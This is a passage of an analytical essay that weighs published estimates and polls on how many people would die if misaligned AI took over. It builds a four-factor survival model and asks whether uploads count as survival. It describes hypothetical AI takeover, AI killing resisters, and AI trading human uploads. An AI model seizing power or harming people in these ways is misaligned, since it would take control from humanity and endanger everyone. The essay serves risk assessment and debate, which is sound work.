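Christiano thought there was roughly a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. This agrees with guesses he published in 2023, when he put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent and the chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI at 11 per cent. He warned that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. Billions of deaths need not mean extinction, so his estimate implies better than even odds that humanity would survive a takeover.

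MacAskill is more optimistic. In May 2026, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) asked why people concerned with the very long-term future had turned to other risks. MacAskill replied that if humans were disempowered, the species would probably survive. He put the chance that it would continue past 2100 at over 50 per cent and "maybe" 80 per cent or more. Disempowerment is broader than takeover, and he thinks that in most such cases people would feel fairly content with what had happened. His estimate also counts a future in which most people die and a few survive.

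Yudkowsky and Soares are near-certain that everyone would die. Neither has published a calculation like Greenblatt's. Soares thought it unlikely that humanity would live on in the Solar System with limited technology, and said he had not thought much about the alternatives because they mattered little to him compared with losing the wider universe.

A pessimistic reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance that the AIs would care even a little about humans, for any reason, at 10–15 per cent at most. The reader allowed about 1 per cent for preferences left over from training, 1 per cent for trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5–10 per cent for dealings with aliens. The figure for training is so low because the reader thought that an AI that cared about humans in the right way would be nearly aligned, and a nearly aligned AI would not have taken over.

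That warning is fair, because a takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly, so the good behaviour of today's models should count for less if we assume one. But odds of 1 per cent seem too low. An AI that took over could want nearly everything for itself and still care enough about humanity to give up a billionth of its resources.

### Would a takeover kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone?

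John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or almost total extermination. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, which would give an AI a reason to kill them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths soar. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a middling share.

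Levin gave a 29 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or be reduced to a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo. He gave 8 per cent to AI killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to fewer deaths than that. These three figures allow for the possibility that AI never takes over. If it did, he expected about 89 per cent of people to die.

That last number holds if takeovers occur only in the deadly 37 per cent of cases. If AIs also took over in another 13 per cent without killing many people, expected deaths given takeover would drop to about two-thirds, even though the deadly cases were unchanged. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from whether they count a loss of control that kills few people as a takeover.

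In the comments on Hutchinson's essay, a participant called Linch likewise found a death rate of around 35 per cent implausible, and thought rates under 5 per cent and over 95 per cent were both more likely. This need not conflict with Greenblatt's arithmetic, because his 35 per cent is an average. If a third of the non-extinction cases killed 95 per cent of people and the rest killed 5 per cent, the average would be exactly 35.

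### What the polls measure

Recent polls don't settle the odds of survival because their questions differ. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the chance of an AI catastrophe, means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control to others. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction and permanent disempowerment combined by 2100.

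The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming slow progress, the figure was 2 per cent. Even if every such catastrophe were a takeover, the 10 per cent figure could reflect a 10 per cent chance of a takeover that was certain to kill that many people, or a 20 per cent chance of one that had a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The survey is therefore as consistent with Yudkowsky's view of takeover as with Christiano's.

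*Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, had separate questions on mass loss of life and on disempowerment without it. Given AI of roughly human ability, the median estimate was 15 per cent for each. If every mass loss of life came from a takeover, these estimates would make about half of takeovers deadly. But only 12 people answered the first question and between five and seven the second.

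### Changing the inputs

To see what the odds depend on, suppose that humanity survives only if four things hold. The AIs have some motive to keep people, the motive is enough to protect them from industrial expansion, the AIs don't want people dead or transformed, and the takeover leaves somebody alive. With Greenblatt's inputs, the chance of survival is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.66.

This gives a 34 per cent chance of extinction, higher than his 25 per cent, because it assumes that everyone dies whenever the motive is insufficient. A sceptic could change the inputs as follows.

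| Change | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Chance of any motive falls from 85% to 12.5% | 10% |
| Chance that the motive is enough falls from 85% to 20% | 16% |
| Chance that the takeover kills everyone rises from 5% to 50% | 35% |
| Chance that AIs want everyone dead or transformed rises from 4% to 20% | 55% |
| All four changes | 1% |

The 12.5 per cent is the middle of the pessimistic reader's range, and the other changes are illustrations. Halving any of the four factors halves the chance of survival, but the motive changes the result most because people disagree about it most.

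Whether the motive is enough comes a close second, and it is hard to separate from whether the AI has a motive at all. An AI with only fixed-value care might let people die to gain an extra galaxy. Some would say its motive was too weak, while Greenblatt, who has fixed-share care in mind, would say it had none. Anyone who lowers both probabilities for this reason counts the same doubt twice.

Four pessimistic guesses are enough to make extinction nearly certain, even if none of them is extreme. Someone who gave each condition a 95 per cent chance would still get an 81 per cent chance of survival, close to MacAskill's upper figure. Multiplying the chances treats the conditions as independent, which is probably too pessimistic. The good outcomes would tend to occur together, because an AI with a strong motive to keep people would be less likely to kill them all during the takeover.

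### Do uploads count?

Greenblatt defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He counts uploads as alive if they would accept their condition on reflection, but scans that an AI stored and never ran would not count. He said that treating all uploads without informed consent as deaths would make little difference to his numbers, because he expects an AI that keeps people at all to keep many of them in their bodies. Rounding people up for shelters would delay the AI a little, but so would rounding them up for scanning.

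One of his critics thought uploads much more likely, since an AI could trade them with more kinds of buyer. On that view the definition matters enormously. Take Greenblatt's 75 per cent chance that humanity avoids extinction, and let u be the share of those cases in which people exist only as uploads. The chance that any humans survive in their bodies is

0.75 × (1 − u).

This is 68 per cent if u is a tenth and under 8 per cent if u is nine-tenths. Two people could agree on everything an AI would do, yet one could report odds of survival of 75 per cent and the other 8 per cent. Another reader thought that many religious people would find being uploaded and sold to an alien zoo more frightening than death, so the lower figure might be the relevant one for them.

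### Which decisions depend on the figure?

Greenblatt thinks the likelihood of extinction after an AI takeover should change few decisions. Whether it is 10 or 90 per cent, humans would lose control of their future, which he expects to be much worse as a result. Christiano likewise called a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of billions of deaths unacceptable.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that chance by Greenblatt's odds for what happens after takeover gives a 9 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of death for an average person. Using a sceptic's 99 per cent chance of extinction after takeover instead would raise both figures to about 35 per cent. Few people would accept even the lower risks if they could avoid them.

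Some choices do depend on the odds. Hutchinson was deciding whether to prioritize misaligned AI or people who might use AI to seize power, and the case for prioritizing misaligned AI is stronger if it is much more likely to cause human extinction. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, so measures that reduced those deaths would be worth having even if AIs eventually took over.

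The figure also affects what people can honestly tell the public. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He wrote that if near-certain death is false, announcing it would be deceptive, as it would be for climate activists to say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares would call even the survival he finds plausible a kind of death. He replied that people have always warned their friends of lethal dangers without adding a caveat about the afterlife.
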